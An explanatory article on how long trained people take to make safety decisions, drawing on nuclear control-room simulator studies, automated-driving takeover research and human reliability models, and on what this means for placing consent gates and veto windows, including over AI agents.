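# Human decision time and the placement of authorization gates in safety-critical control

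## What is a deliberate authorization, and why does time decide whether it works?

An authorization gate is a point at which a control system may not take an action until a person has approved it or had the chance to stop it. Designers put these gates in reactors, chemical plants, aircraft, weapons and, lately, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), usually where a wrong action could do serious harm and a person might spot the mistake first. The gate works only if that person has time to notice that a decision is due, understand the situation, decide, and act before the harm occurs.

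In a hypothetical plant, a tank feeds cooling water to a chemical reactor. A fault in the supply causes the tank's level to drop. In 30 minutes the tank will be dry and the reactor will overheat. The control system sounds an alarm and proposes starting a standby pump, which draws on a reserve of water. It then waits for an operator to approve.

Two faults look the same on the level gauge. If the main pump has stopped, the standby pump will refill the tank. If the supply pipe has split, the standby pump will send the reserve out through the split too, so the operator should refuse it and bring in water by another line. An operator who works out that the main pump has stopped, considers what the standby pump will do and then approves has given a deliberate authorization. An operator who approves because the alarm is loud and the button is lit has not, but that approval also opens the gate and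 looks identical in the plant's log.

A full response has four stages: the operator detects the alarm, diagnoses the fault, decides what to do, and acts. *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, 1984), the last report of a research programme that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), used nearly the same four stages for reactor operators. It also describes an older account that begins with shock, a stage designers easily forget, in which the operator takes no positive action. The operator then has to check that the automatic systems have worked and read the right procedure before touching a control. The decision latency is the time from the alarm to the decision. The time required is the decision latency plus the time to carry out the action.

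### The timing condition

Kozinsky and colleagues set out the basic condition as N660, a draft American standard for reactor design, then stated it. The designer starts with the interval between the event and the moment at which the plant passes a design limit. The delay in the equipment and the process comes off that interval, because a pump takes time to start and water takes time to arrive. The time from the event to the first alarm comes off too, since nobody can respond to a fault that nobody knows about. Whatever remains is the time available. If it is long enough, the designer may leave the action to the operators, and if it is not, the designer has to automate it. In symbols:

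$$T_{\text{harm}} - T_{\text{alarm}} - T_{\text{equipment}} > T_{\text{required}}$$

The time margin is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right.

Suppose the tank runs dry 30 minutes after the fault. The alarm sounds at 4 minutes, and the standby pump needs 6 minutes to restore the flow once started, which leaves the crew 20 minutes to respond. If they take 1 minute to register the alarm, 8 to work out the fault, 2 to decide and 3 to start the pump, they need 14 minutes and have 6 to spare. If the level sensor responded 3 minutes later, that margin would be halved, even though the crew worked just as fast.

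Analysts of fires in nuclear plants divide up time in much the same way. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* defines a "system time window" that runs from the reactor's shutdown to the unwanted end state. The analyst has to fit three intervals into that window: the delay before the operators receive a cue, the time they take to diagnose the problem and plan a response, and the time they take to work the controls.

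On a typical night, the crew has 6 minutes to spare. On another night, with a new crew member and a second alarm ringing elsewhere, the diagnosis might take 18 minutes and the whole response 24. The water would then arrive 4 minutes after the tank had run dry, and quick responses on other nights would not make up for that. The average response time is therefore a poor guide to whether a gate works. If a designer set the time available equal to the median response time, the gate would fail half the time.

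Operators also tend to respond more slowly in the worst accidents. N660 allowed more time for rare, severe accidents than for disturbances that a plant sees about once a year, on the grounds that operators would be under more stress and would know the procedures less well. The time available should therefore be compared with the slowest response that one can reasonably expect in the hardest fault the gate has to cover. Kozinsky and colleagues accordingly built a computer simulation of operators that gives a probability distribution, rather than a single typical figure, for the time to complete an action correctly. Draft NRC guidance on manual actions by operators during fires calls for those actions to be both feasible and reliable. An action is feasible if a crew can finish it in time, but calling it reliable requires knowing that nearly every crew will. Some national nuclear rules go further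 and set a fixed period, commonly 30 minutes, during which a design may not rely on a person at all.

Kozinsky and colleagues nonetheless thought N660 inadequate, because it treated reliability only as a function of time. Too little time can by itself make a response fail, but in their words "sufficient time alone will not guarantee reliable operation". An operator who has an hour to decide but is relying on a stuck gauge may still approve the wrong action. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines under AI control, likewise treats information and authority, along with time, as necessary for an operator's intervention to protect anyone. Enough time is therefore necessary for a gate to work, whoever is on duty, but it is not sufficient.

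### Reactions and considered decisions

The time a person needs depends on the kind of thinking the task requires. Jens Rasmussen divided human performance into three levels in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention. For example, an experienced driver brakes at a red light but could hardly explain how. Rule-based behaviour follows a remembered rule or a written procedure, such as "if the level is low and the main pump is off, start the standby pump". Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no known rule fits the situation. The person has to picture how the system works, make a plan, and test it against that picture or by trial and error. The boundary between skill-based and rule-based behaviour is blurred and shifts with training.

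Rasmussen illustrates the levels with a single flowmeter. An operator holding the flow steady treats the needle as a continuous signal and corrects each drift from the set point. An operator working through a routine treats it as a sign that calls for a rule: if the valve is closed and the needle is not where it should be, recalibrate the meter. If the needle is still wrong after recalibration, the rule no longer helps, and the operator must reason about the pipes and valves to find the cause, which "could be a leak", as Rasmussen notes beside the dial. The time needed for a sensible response differs greatly across these cases, even though the instrument and the reading are the same.

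The same distinction applies to the tank. Pressing a button when an alarm sounds is a reaction, which a practised operator can complete in a second or two. Working out whether the pump has stopped or the pipe has split is a considered decision, and it needs knowledge-based reasoning unless a written rule distinguishes the two faults. A designer who measures response time by the button press alone leaves out the time this decision takes.

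People also lose time when they switch from following rules to reasoning. Rasmussen quotes what operators told Congress about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Faust said the crew had been trying to decide which of several procedures to follow, when none had been written for what was happening. Frederick had taken a high level reading to mean too much water because he interpreted the gauge using emergency procedures that assumed a different accident. Rasmussen adds that people reasoning through a complex system can hold only a few elements in mind at once, prefer a chain of simple steps, and seldom go back to try another line of reasoning. A wrong first diagnosis can therefore use up most of the available time before anyone questions it.

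One way to shorten diagnosis is to replace the operator's reasoning with rules. Kozinsky and colleagues report that by 1984 the nuclear industry was introducing procedures based on symptoms. The operator confirms that something has gone wrong, classifies the readings, and follows the rule for that class, without first having to identify the accident. This moves much of the deliberation to the people who wrote the procedure, so how well the gate works depends on how well they anticipated what could go wrong.

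AI controllers make this problem worse because they can propose actions faster than people can assess them. A reviewer who needs ten minutes for one proposal cannot deliberate on six that arrive in that time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed autonomous operation among the abilities in which AI was improving most.

### Consent gates, veto windows and automatic action

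At a consent gate, the system acts only if a person approves. A veto window is a limited period in which the person can stop an action that would otherwise go ahead. Fully automatic action has no gate, though the system may report afterwards what it did.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a scale of automation that separates these arrangements. Most readers now meet the scale in a shortened form, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces and criticises. The right-hand column below adds what happens at each level if the person does not respond.

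| Level | What the computer does | If the person gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves (consent gate) | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts (veto window) | The action goes ahead |
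| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | The action has already happened |

In the original wording of level 6, as Johnson and colleagues give it, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The later, shortened version gives the human "a restricted time to veto" and no longer requires that the time be sufficient. A ten-second window for a question that takes ten minutes to answer therefore qualifies as level 6 under the later wording, but would not have qualified under the original.

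A veto also works only if someone is already watching. Johnson and colleagues point out that level 6 presumes that someone is monitoring the computer as it works, but the original table lists no function for stopping it. If the operator is out of the control room during a five-minute veto window, the computer proceeds as if the operator had agreed.

Two of their other objections matter to anyone who uses the scale to place a gate. First, Sheridan and Verplank wrote it for a single elementary decision, but later authors applied it to whole systems. The tank alone involves several decisions (whether the alarm is real, what the fault is, which remedy fits), and a designer could automate each to a different degree. Second, the levels don't reliably rank how much control the operator has. A computer that narrows the options to a few is at level 3, low on the scale, but if the operator has no other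 way to learn what the options are, the filtering may affect the outcome more than the operator's choice does. For example, a screen that offers only "start standby pump" and "wait" leaves out the right response to a split pipe.

### When no answer comes

A system's timeout default is what it does if no decision arrives in time. In a veto window, the default is to carry out the proposed action. At a plain consent gate, it is to do nothing, which in the tank plant lets the reactor overheat. A late decision can therefore cause opposite failures. If the main pump has stopped, the consent gate holds back a pump that the plant needs, whereas if the pipe has split, the veto window lets the reserve drain out through the hole.

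Neither default suits a plant that might have either fault. A third choice is to move to a safe state, where the system can stay without harm while people think. Suppose the control system shuts down the chemical reactor after ten minutes without an answer, and the stopped reactor no longer needs the water. The shutdown loses a batch of product but gives the operators hours to find out what broke. The pump can stay behind a consent gate, because a missing decision no longer leads to harm.

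Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot reach a safe state by stopping. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that stopping at once can also be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person or object. The safest option may be a controlled move to the state with the least risk for that task. That move also takes time, which leaves less for the authorization decision.

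### Automation bias

A person with enough time may still not use it to check. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, distinguishes two errors that this bias produces. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The crew makes this error if the tank's level alarm fails and nobody looks at the flow readings. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The operator makes this error by approving the standby pump while a camera shows water spreading across the floor.

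Skitka tested 80 students on a simplified flight task. They kept a marker on a moving target, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map, and pressed others when gauges entered a red zone. A gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds, so a slow response counted as a miss. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were. On 6 of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong directive, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. If we treat these students as an authorization gate, their catch rate (the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops) was about 35 percent.

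Overconfidence in the aid does not explain this, because the students estimated its reliability at about 82 percent when it was actually 94. They also responded correctly about 89 percent of the time with the aid and 84 percent without it, so removing it would have led to more mistakes overall. But the errors the aid introduced occurred when it was wrong, and an authorization gate exists to catch those cases. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, so these rates may not carry over to trained crews.

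## How long do trained people take to reach a decision?

Much of the best evidence on how long trained people take to make a safety decision comes from nuclear control rooms. One of the most detailed series of measurements began in 1980 in the Oak Ridge programme that Kozinsky and colleagues later completed.

### The Oak Ridge simulator experiments

Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, timed 24 groups of operators from three utilities in a full-scale replica of a boiling-water reactor's control room. Each group had four or five members, nearly all licensed operators, who had come for annual refresher training. They knew that faults were coming but not which ones. Software recorded the state of every light, meter and switch, so the times are accurate to about a second.

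For most events, timing started at the first clear alarm. It stopped when anyone in the group took the first significant step that the procedures called for. For each of the ten events, the table gives the median time and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95 groups in 100 would be expected to act.

| Simulated event | Severity class | Median (seconds) | 95th percentile (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
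| Damage to the reactor fuel | Most severe | 7 | 22 |
| Loss of cooling during shutdown | Moderate | 7 | 56 |
| Feedwater pump stops | Moderate | 10 | 54 |
| Feedwater flow controller fails | Moderate | 12 | 69 |
| Loss of all off-site power | Infrequent | 12 | 54 |
| Turbine trips | Moderate | 17 | 54 |
| Leak in a condenser tube | Moderate | 75 | 321 |
| Steam relief valve sticks open | Infrequent | 89 | 349 |
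| High radioactivity in cooling water | Moderate | 112 | 297 |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | Moderate | 185 | 386 |

The events fall into a quick group and a slow one, which Beare and colleagues attribute to differences in the alarms and the work involved. When off-site power fails, relays behind the panels close with a loud bang, a burst of alarms follows, and every operator has memorised what to do first. A stuck relief valve is harder because someone has to leave the main control board and read a temperature recorder on a back panel to find out which valve has opened. When a condenser tube leaks, the crew has to check several instruments to learn which of four condensers to isolate.

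Severity did not explain the response times. The draft standard N660 allowed more time for severe accidents, yet fuel damage, the only event in the most severe class, got the fastest response. The alarms for fuel damage were specific, and the first action was simple. The result is weak evidence against the standard's reasoning, because only three of the ten events came from the two more severe classes and people in a simulator know that no real plant is at risk. Still, it suggests that designers who want to predict response time should look first at how clearly the alarm identifies the fault.

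The spread within each event matters as much as the median. In the condenser leak, the quickest group acted after 15 seconds and the slowest after 299. The times roughly followed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve and a few very long times stretch out the slow end. For such a distribution

$$t_{95} = t_{50}\, e^{1.645\,\sigma}$$

where $t_{50}$ is the median, $t_{95}$ the 95th percentile and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. Across the ten events the 95th percentile was between two and eight times the median. These slow-end figures are themselves estimates from fitted lines. For the condenser leak, the estimate of 321 seconds is longer than any time the simulator recorded.

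A first action also takes less thought than a deliberate authorization. Seven seconds is enough to carry out a memorised step, the kind of rule-based behaviour that Rasmussen described, but hardly enough to consider whether to take it. A single figure for the time to first action can also cover very different responses, as in the case of the failed feedwater controller. One group switched the feedwater to manual within 4 seconds and kept the reactor running. Eight groups failed to control the water level in time, and the reactor shut itself down. For one of those eight, the "first action" at 23 seconds was a step in dealing with the shutdown.

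These times are also for whole groups, measured until the first member acted. Beare and colleagues point out that a group of four has about a 94 percent chance of including at least one person who is faster than average. If the four worked independently and their times followed the same distribution, only about 16 percent of people working alone would have acted by the time half of such groups had. This figure is rough because real crew members talk to each other and watch different panels, but the timing of a gate with a single approver should not be based on crew times.

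The groups also missed 33 of 614 required control movements, or 5.4 percent. Beare and colleagues counted only movements that a written procedure named and required unconditionally. A standard handbook of the time put the general rate of omitting a procedural step at about 0.3 percent. Many of the missed movements were minor housekeeping, and skipping one step that involved four switches counted as four errors, so the rate of serious omissions was probably lower.

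Five of the six fastest groups omitted nothing, so haste alone does not explain these omissions. Events with the fastest responses did tend to have more omissions, possibly because operators were working from memory and had not yet opened the procedure. However, there were only eight events, so the pattern could be chance.

### Simulator times and plant records

The Oak Ridge researchers doubted that simulator times would carry over to a working plant, so they collected plant records to check. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) reports that experienced boiling-water crews responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than crews did in the plant records, and that their times varied less. If that factor held for the loss of condenser vacuum, the simulator median of about three minutes would become 18 to 22 minutes in a plant.

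It may not hold, because Krois and Haas call the comparison suggestive but not conclusive, and the results for pressurised-water reactors, the other main American type, went the other way. Relatively inexperienced crews took at least as long in the simulator as operators typically took in the field. When the researchers narrowed the comparison to the plant the simulator copied, the two sets of times were closer.

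Operators filled in many of the logs by hand, often some time after the event, and rounded times to the nearest minute, which is too coarse to measure a 12-second response. Records of serious accidents were scarce. Bott and Haas explained in *Safety Related Operator Action*, the programme's preliminary study, that few such accidents had happened and that automatic systems carried out most of the urgent actions.

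Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky (1982), in *Response times of nuclear power plant operations*, separated sudden events from those that develop slowly. In real plants, response times for the slow events had a much higher median and a much wider range, but in the simulator that difference disappeared. One reason for the gap between simulator and plant times is that a crew in training expects trouble and treats a small drift in a reading as the start of the exercise, whereas a crew on an ordinary shift has good reason to wait and see. Simulator times are therefore likely to be most misleading for the gradual faults that seem to leave plenty of time for a human decision. Across all events, the 95th percentile averaged five times the median.

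### How long diagnosis takes

Later studies timed whole diagnoses, which are closer to what an authorization gate requires. Many used the Halden Reactor Project's control-room laboratory in Norway. *Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators* (Massaiu, 2014) brought together two Halden experiments and one from a training simulator at an American plant.

The most useful of these times are for crews diagnosing a broken steam-generator tube. A pressurised-water reactor passes hot, radioactive water through thin tubes to make steam from a separate supply of clean water. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam side, and the crew must identify and isolate the damaged generator. Massaiu treats the diagnosis as complete when the crew opens the procedure for that fault.

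In a straightforward version of the accident, 14 crews took an average of 10 minutes 15 seconds to reach that point, and the slowest took just over 16 minutes. In a version designed to make the fault harder to detect, a steam line broke at the same time as the tube, and the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak were missing. The average rose to 20 minutes 46 seconds, and the slowest crew needed more than 40 minutes.

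The time limit for isolating the generator was 20 minutes in the simple version and 25 in the complicated one. The average crew took 15 minutes 32 seconds in the simple version but almost 27 minutes in the complicated one, which was over the limit. Some of the specialists who analysed the exercise thought the limits arbitrary, so missing them does not mean that a real plant would have come to harm. The result still shows that one extra fault can double the time a diagnosis takes, even when the crew's eventual task stays the same.

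Experts found these times hard to predict. Before seeing the results, teams of analysts used the same descriptions of the plant and the accident to estimate how the crews would do. For the simple version, their estimates of the time required ranged from 13 to 26 minutes. One team thought crews might wait up to 11 minutes before shutting down the reactor, but the crews took 2 minutes 23 seconds on average, and the slowest took about six and a half minutes. A designer who relies on expert judgement alone could easily put a gate in the wrong place.

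A delay of seconds early in an accident can also shorten the time available later by many minutes. When the steam generators lose their water supply, the reactor keeps boiling off the water left in them until someone shuts it down. Of 29 crews that faced this fault, the one that waited 51 seconds to shut down had less than 30 minutes left to set up emergency cooling, while the fastest crews had about 90 minutes. Nobody can specify in advance how much time a crew will have after this fault, because that depends partly on how quickly the crew shuts down the reactor.

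The NRC's *A Formalized Approach for the Collection of HRA Data*, a 2014 guide to gathering simulator data for human reliability analysis (estimating how often people fail at a task), describes two American crews in the same kind of accident. Both had to decide on "feed and bleed", a last resort in which the crew pumps water into the reactor and deliberately lets coolant out through relief valves. Each crew had close to an hour to start it after losing the water supply; one took 12 minutes 40 seconds and the other about 16 minutes.

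The second crew's log records about ten minutes between the loss of water and a report that the generators' levels had fallen far enough to count as a loss of cooling. The crew took three more minutes to open the right procedure and another three to stop the pumps, start the water injection and open the valves. The response therefore took 16 minutes from the loss of water but six from the report. Comparing decision times across studies requires checking which event each study measured from.

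Crews with the same training also differ in ways that a procedure does not remove. In its final report on the Halden crews, the NRC found that a crew's strategy, sense of urgency and willingness to reason beyond the procedure could improve or worsen its performance. Experience has a less consistent effect. In the boiling-water series, groups with more combined years in power plants responded somewhat faster, but Krois and Haas report a later experiment in which crews with less experienced supervisors tended to finish their tasks sooner.

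The NRC's main source of newer simulator data will not answer many questions about timing. *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* describes a system that the agency developed with a Texas nuclear operator to collect results from routine training. The NRC has published the system's records up to March 2019, sorted by whether operators were detecting alarms, reading meters, diagnosing, deciding or acting. But SACADA was designed to count successes and failures, and Massaiu criticizes it and similar new schemes for leaving out timing.

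It is also unclear whether digital control rooms have changed the times. Halden's laboratory uses computer screens instead of panels of dials, and Massaiu found that American crews' times there and at their own training simulator were broadly in line with those of the Swedish crews. But the crews, procedures and accident details all differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the screens. Comparing Halden's times, which are in minutes, with Oak Ridge's, which are in seconds, would be worse because Oak Ridge measured only the time to the first correct action.

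### Taking back control of a car

Drivers of partly automated cars face the same problem with less time. The car steers and brakes until it meets a situation it cannot handle, then signals the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of these takeovers in their 2019 meta-analysis, *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. The mean takeover times for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds and averaged about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet or looking at something other than the road. They responded faster in urgent situations and when the request came as a sound or a vibration.

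Many of those experiments confronted the driver with an imminent hazard. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, published in 2017, Eriksson and Stanton instead asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong. The median takeover time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6 seconds for drivers who had been reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds. Drivers who could choose their own pace took longer than the emergency experiments would suggest, so a time limit based only on emergency data will hurry many drivers who could safely take longer.

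All these times end when the driver starts to steer or brake, or switches the automation off, so they give little indication of whether the driver has understood the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter tested that in a 2017 laboratory study, *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judge their speeds. Accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving once the scenes lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

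Physical control recovers slowly too. Merat, Jamson and colleagues reported in *Transition to Manual*, a 2014 simulator study, that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steady their steering. A driver may have both hands on the wheel after three seconds and still not know how fast the car in the next lane is approaching. Three seconds may be enough to decide whether to brake in a straight line, but deciding whether to change lanes requires an understanding of the scene that takes several times longer to build.

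### What makes a decision take longer

Drivers who have stopped watching the road are "out of the loop": they no longer follow what the system is doing closely enough to take over. Endsley and Kiris studied this effect in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. When the program failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide for themselves, and the slowdown occurred in those with a poorer grasp of the situation. People lost the most understanding under full automation and less when they had kept some part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed this loss to people passively receiving information instead of actively working through it.

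The better the automation works between authorization requests, the less the approver has to do, and the more of the available time they will spend catching up when a request arrives. Decision times measured with people who were already following the process will therefore be too short for an approver who was doing something else.

Overlapping faults slow people down even when they have been busy throughout. In the accident that the NRC traced minute by minute, a steam-generator tube broke as the second crew restored the water supply. At first, the water they were adding could have explained the rising level in that generator. The crew took 29 minutes from the break to open the procedure for isolating the generator, nearly three times the average in Halden's simple version. Five minutes after they isolated it, a relief valve opened and released reactor coolant into the air.

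Another crew in the same data missed the procedure's one-minute deadline for stopping the reactor coolant pumps. An electrical fault had shut down several systems at once, including the cooling for the pumps' seals. After an operator reported that one set of cooling pumps was not running, the crew took another 1 minute 40 seconds to stop the reactor coolant pumps, and the seals overheated.

Surprise lengthens the first stage of a response, in which a person accepts that something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster if they had already done so once in the same experiment. This is another reason to distrust times from training sessions, where people expect faults. At Oak Ridge, eight groups reacted to the failed feedwater controller before its alarm sounded, and Beare and colleagues doubted that as many operators would do so on an ordinary shift.

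The Oak Ridge data provide only limited evidence about sleepiness. One utility's operators trained between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. Their typical times were longer than the day-shift groups' on several events, but the difference was statistically reliable only for the condenser leak (104 seconds against 51), and on that event the groups that trained in the evening took about as long as the night groups. Only three groups trained at night, and the simulator copied the day-shift operators' own plant. The night groups omitted no required steps. People woken from deep sleep, however, can reason slowly for about half an hour, which matters for any system that pages an approver at night.

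Consulting other people also takes time, but it can catch mistakes. In the first of the NRC's two feed-and-bleed runs, the supervisor skipped the step for stopping the reactor coolant pumps. The shift technical advisor, an engineer who supports the crew with monitoring and diagnosis, noticed the omission, and the crew stopped the pumps 30 seconds after starting feed and bleed. A designer who removes the second person to save half a minute also loses this check. Krois and Haas report that in an experiment with pressurised-water crews, supervisors who had a shift technical advisor felt a lower mental workload than those who did not.

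### Typical times by task

The slow-end figures below are 95th percentiles for the Oak Ridge events, the slowest crew's time for the tube ruptures, the slowest driver's time for the unhurried takeovers, and the highest mean from any experimental condition for takeovers in general. All the figures come from simulators or laboratories, except for a few road tests among the driving studies, so decisions in a working plant may take considerably longer.

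| Task | Typical time | Slow end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over an automated car, all conditions | 3 seconds | 20 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |
| Take over with no urgency, while reading | 6 seconds | 21 seconds | Eriksson and Stanton |
| Learn where the surrounding cars are | 7 to 12 seconds | Not reported | Lu and colleagues |
| Judge how fast those cars are moving | 20 seconds or more | Not reported | Lu and colleagues |
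| Steady the steering after a takeover | 35 to 40 seconds | Not reported | Merat and colleagues |
| Take a first action after a clear control-room alarm | 7 to 17 seconds | 22 to 69 seconds | Beare and colleagues |
| Take a first action when the crew must first check or search | 1 to 3 minutes | 5 to 6.5 minutes | Beare and colleagues |
| Diagnose a simple tube rupture | 10 minutes | 16 minutes | Massaiu |
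| Diagnose a tube rupture that a second fault hides | 21 minutes | 41 minutes | Massaiu |
| Diagnose the hidden rupture and isolate the generator | 27 minutes | 45 minutes | Massaiu |

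## How does the chance of failure change with the time allowed?

Human reliability analysis turns the spread in response times into a probability of failure. The starting point is the chance of being late, which is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available:

$$P_t = P(T_{\text{required}} > T_{\text{available}})$$

If the time available is fixed at $t$ and response times follow the log-normal distribution that the Oak Ridge crews' times roughly fitted, the chance is

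$$P_t = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/t_{50})}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $t_{50}$ and $\sigma$ are the median and the logarithmic spread, as before, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Suppose the approvers at a gate need a median of 5 minutes and $\sigma$ is 0.6. With 10 minutes available, $\ln 2/0.6$ is about 1.16, and the chance of a late decision is about 12 percent. It falls to 3.4 percent with 15 minutes and 0.14 percent with 30. A designer who will accept one late decision in a hundred has to allow about 20 minutes, four times the median.

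These results depend heavily on $\sigma$. The table keeps the median at 5 minutes and changes only the spread.

| Time available | Late if σ = 0.28 | Late if σ = 0.6 | Late if σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 12% | 24% |
| 15 minutes | 0.004% | 3.4% | 14% |
| 30 minutes | Under 0.0001% | 0.14% | 3.7% |

The smallest value of $\sigma$, 0.28, comes from the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, the agency's current method, published in 2022. It is for analysts who have only a single estimate of the time required. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory derived the figure from the times that control-room crews took to complete their actions, and the NRC warns that it may be too optimistic for work elsewhere in a plant. At this value, the 95th percentile is only about 1.6 times the median.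 The Oak Ridge researchers found an average ratio of five, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 1.0.

Both values may be right for different tasks. When the Halden crews diagnosed a simple tube rupture, the slowest of the 14 took about 1.6 times the average, which fits the smaller value. When a second fault hid the rupture, the slowest took about twice the average. A designer who assumes 0.28 for a fault that few operators have seen could calculate that one decision in 150 will be late when the true figure is one in eight or worse.

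The NRC notes that differences in training are one of many reasons a few crews take far longer than the rest. The IDHEAS-ECA software therefore does not accept a single number for the time required.

The time available varies too, because nobody knows exactly when a tank will run dry. The analyst therefore takes each possible deadline, finds the chance that the crew has not finished by then, and weights it by how likely that deadline is:

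$$P_t = \int_0^\infty \left[1 - F_{\text{required}}(t)\right] f_{\text{available}}(t)\, dt$$

Here $F_{\text{required}}(t)$ is the probability that the crew has finished by time $t$, and $f_{\text{available}}(t)$ is the probability density of the deadline.

In an NRC example, the time required has a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24. If the deadline is exactly 30 minutes, the chance of being late is 0.013 percent. If the deadline instead has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35, the chance rises to 0.29 percent with a log-normal distribution and 2.5 percent with a Weibull distribution, which gives more weight to early deadlines. The typical margin is 10 minutes in every version, but the chance of being late varies by a factor of nearly 200. The example also assumes unusually uniform crews. Raising the $\sigma$ of their times from 0.11 to the NRC's own value of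 0.28 would increase the log-normal result from 0.29 percent to about 8.5 percent.

IDHEAS-ECA counts the delay while the plant responds as part of the time required, whereas the draft standard N660 subtracted it from the time available. Either approach works if the analyst counts the delay exactly once.

### Time-reliability curves

A time-reliability curve shows the chance that a crew has still not responded correctly after a given time. The best-known curve appears in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The table compares THERP's nominal curve for diagnosing a single abnormal event with the example above (median 5 minutes, $\sigma$ 0.6).

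| Time since the signal | Not diagnosed, THERP | Late, log-normal example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% | 99.6% |
| 10 minutes | 10% | 12% |
| 20 minutes | 1% | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| 60 minutes | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| 1,500 minutes (about a day) | 0.001% | Effectively zero |

The two curves are nearly the same for the first half hour. After that, the log-normal curve keeps falling steeply, while THERP's flattens out and takes another 24 hours to fall by a factor of ten. The flatter tail is more believable because a crew that still hasn't diagnosed a fault after an hour has probably misunderstood it rather than just being slow, and another hour may not help.

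THERP's figures are medians of wide ranges. From 10 to 30 minutes, the range extends a factor of 10 above and below the median, and at later times it extends a factor of 30. *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program* (Weston, Whitehead and Graves, 1987) points out that the figures came mainly from expert opinion, which the THERP handbook itself describes as speculative.

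The Halden times suggest that the curve can be too optimistic. On the THERP curve, only 10 percent of crews still lack a diagnosis after 10 minutes, but the Halden crews took an average of 10 minutes 15 seconds to diagnose the simple tube rupture, so roughly half of them were still working on it after 10 minutes. The comparison is not exact, because the crews spent some of that time on the steps of a general emergency procedure. THERP moves the whole curve 10 minutes later for a second event at almost the same time. The second fault at Halden delayed the average diagnosis by ten and a half minutes, though the missing radiation readings contributed to the delay.

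Other methods from the early 1980s used different numbers of curves. The operator action tree, published in the NRC report NUREG/CR-3010, separates failures to observe, to decide and to carry out the decision. It uses one time-reliability curve, for the diagnosis. Weston and colleagues note that it assumes a crew that decides correctly will then act without error. The time-reliability correlation, developed for use with the tree, has three curves, one each for Rasmussen's skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Its data ranged from times for simple learned responses to estimates that groups of experts agreed on for clinical judgements.

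The Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model also has three curves, but it measures time in multiples of the median response time. In its published curves, at twice the median, about 2 percent of crews have not yet responded when the response is skill-based, 12 percent when it is rule-based and 19 percent when it is knowledge-based. At three times the median, the figures are about 0.03, 3 and 8 percent. Allowing the same multiple of the median therefore gives a much lower chance of failure for a practised response than for one that requires reasoning.

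The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American utilities' research body, then tested HCR in simulators in its Operator Reliability Experiments (ORE). The response times did not divide neatly into the three types of behaviour. *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events* (Dawson, 2007) describes the revised method, HCR/ORE, which uses a log-normal distribution of response times. In this method, $\sigma$ is usually between about 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the reactor type and the cue that prompts the action, so the 0.6 in the example is near the middle.

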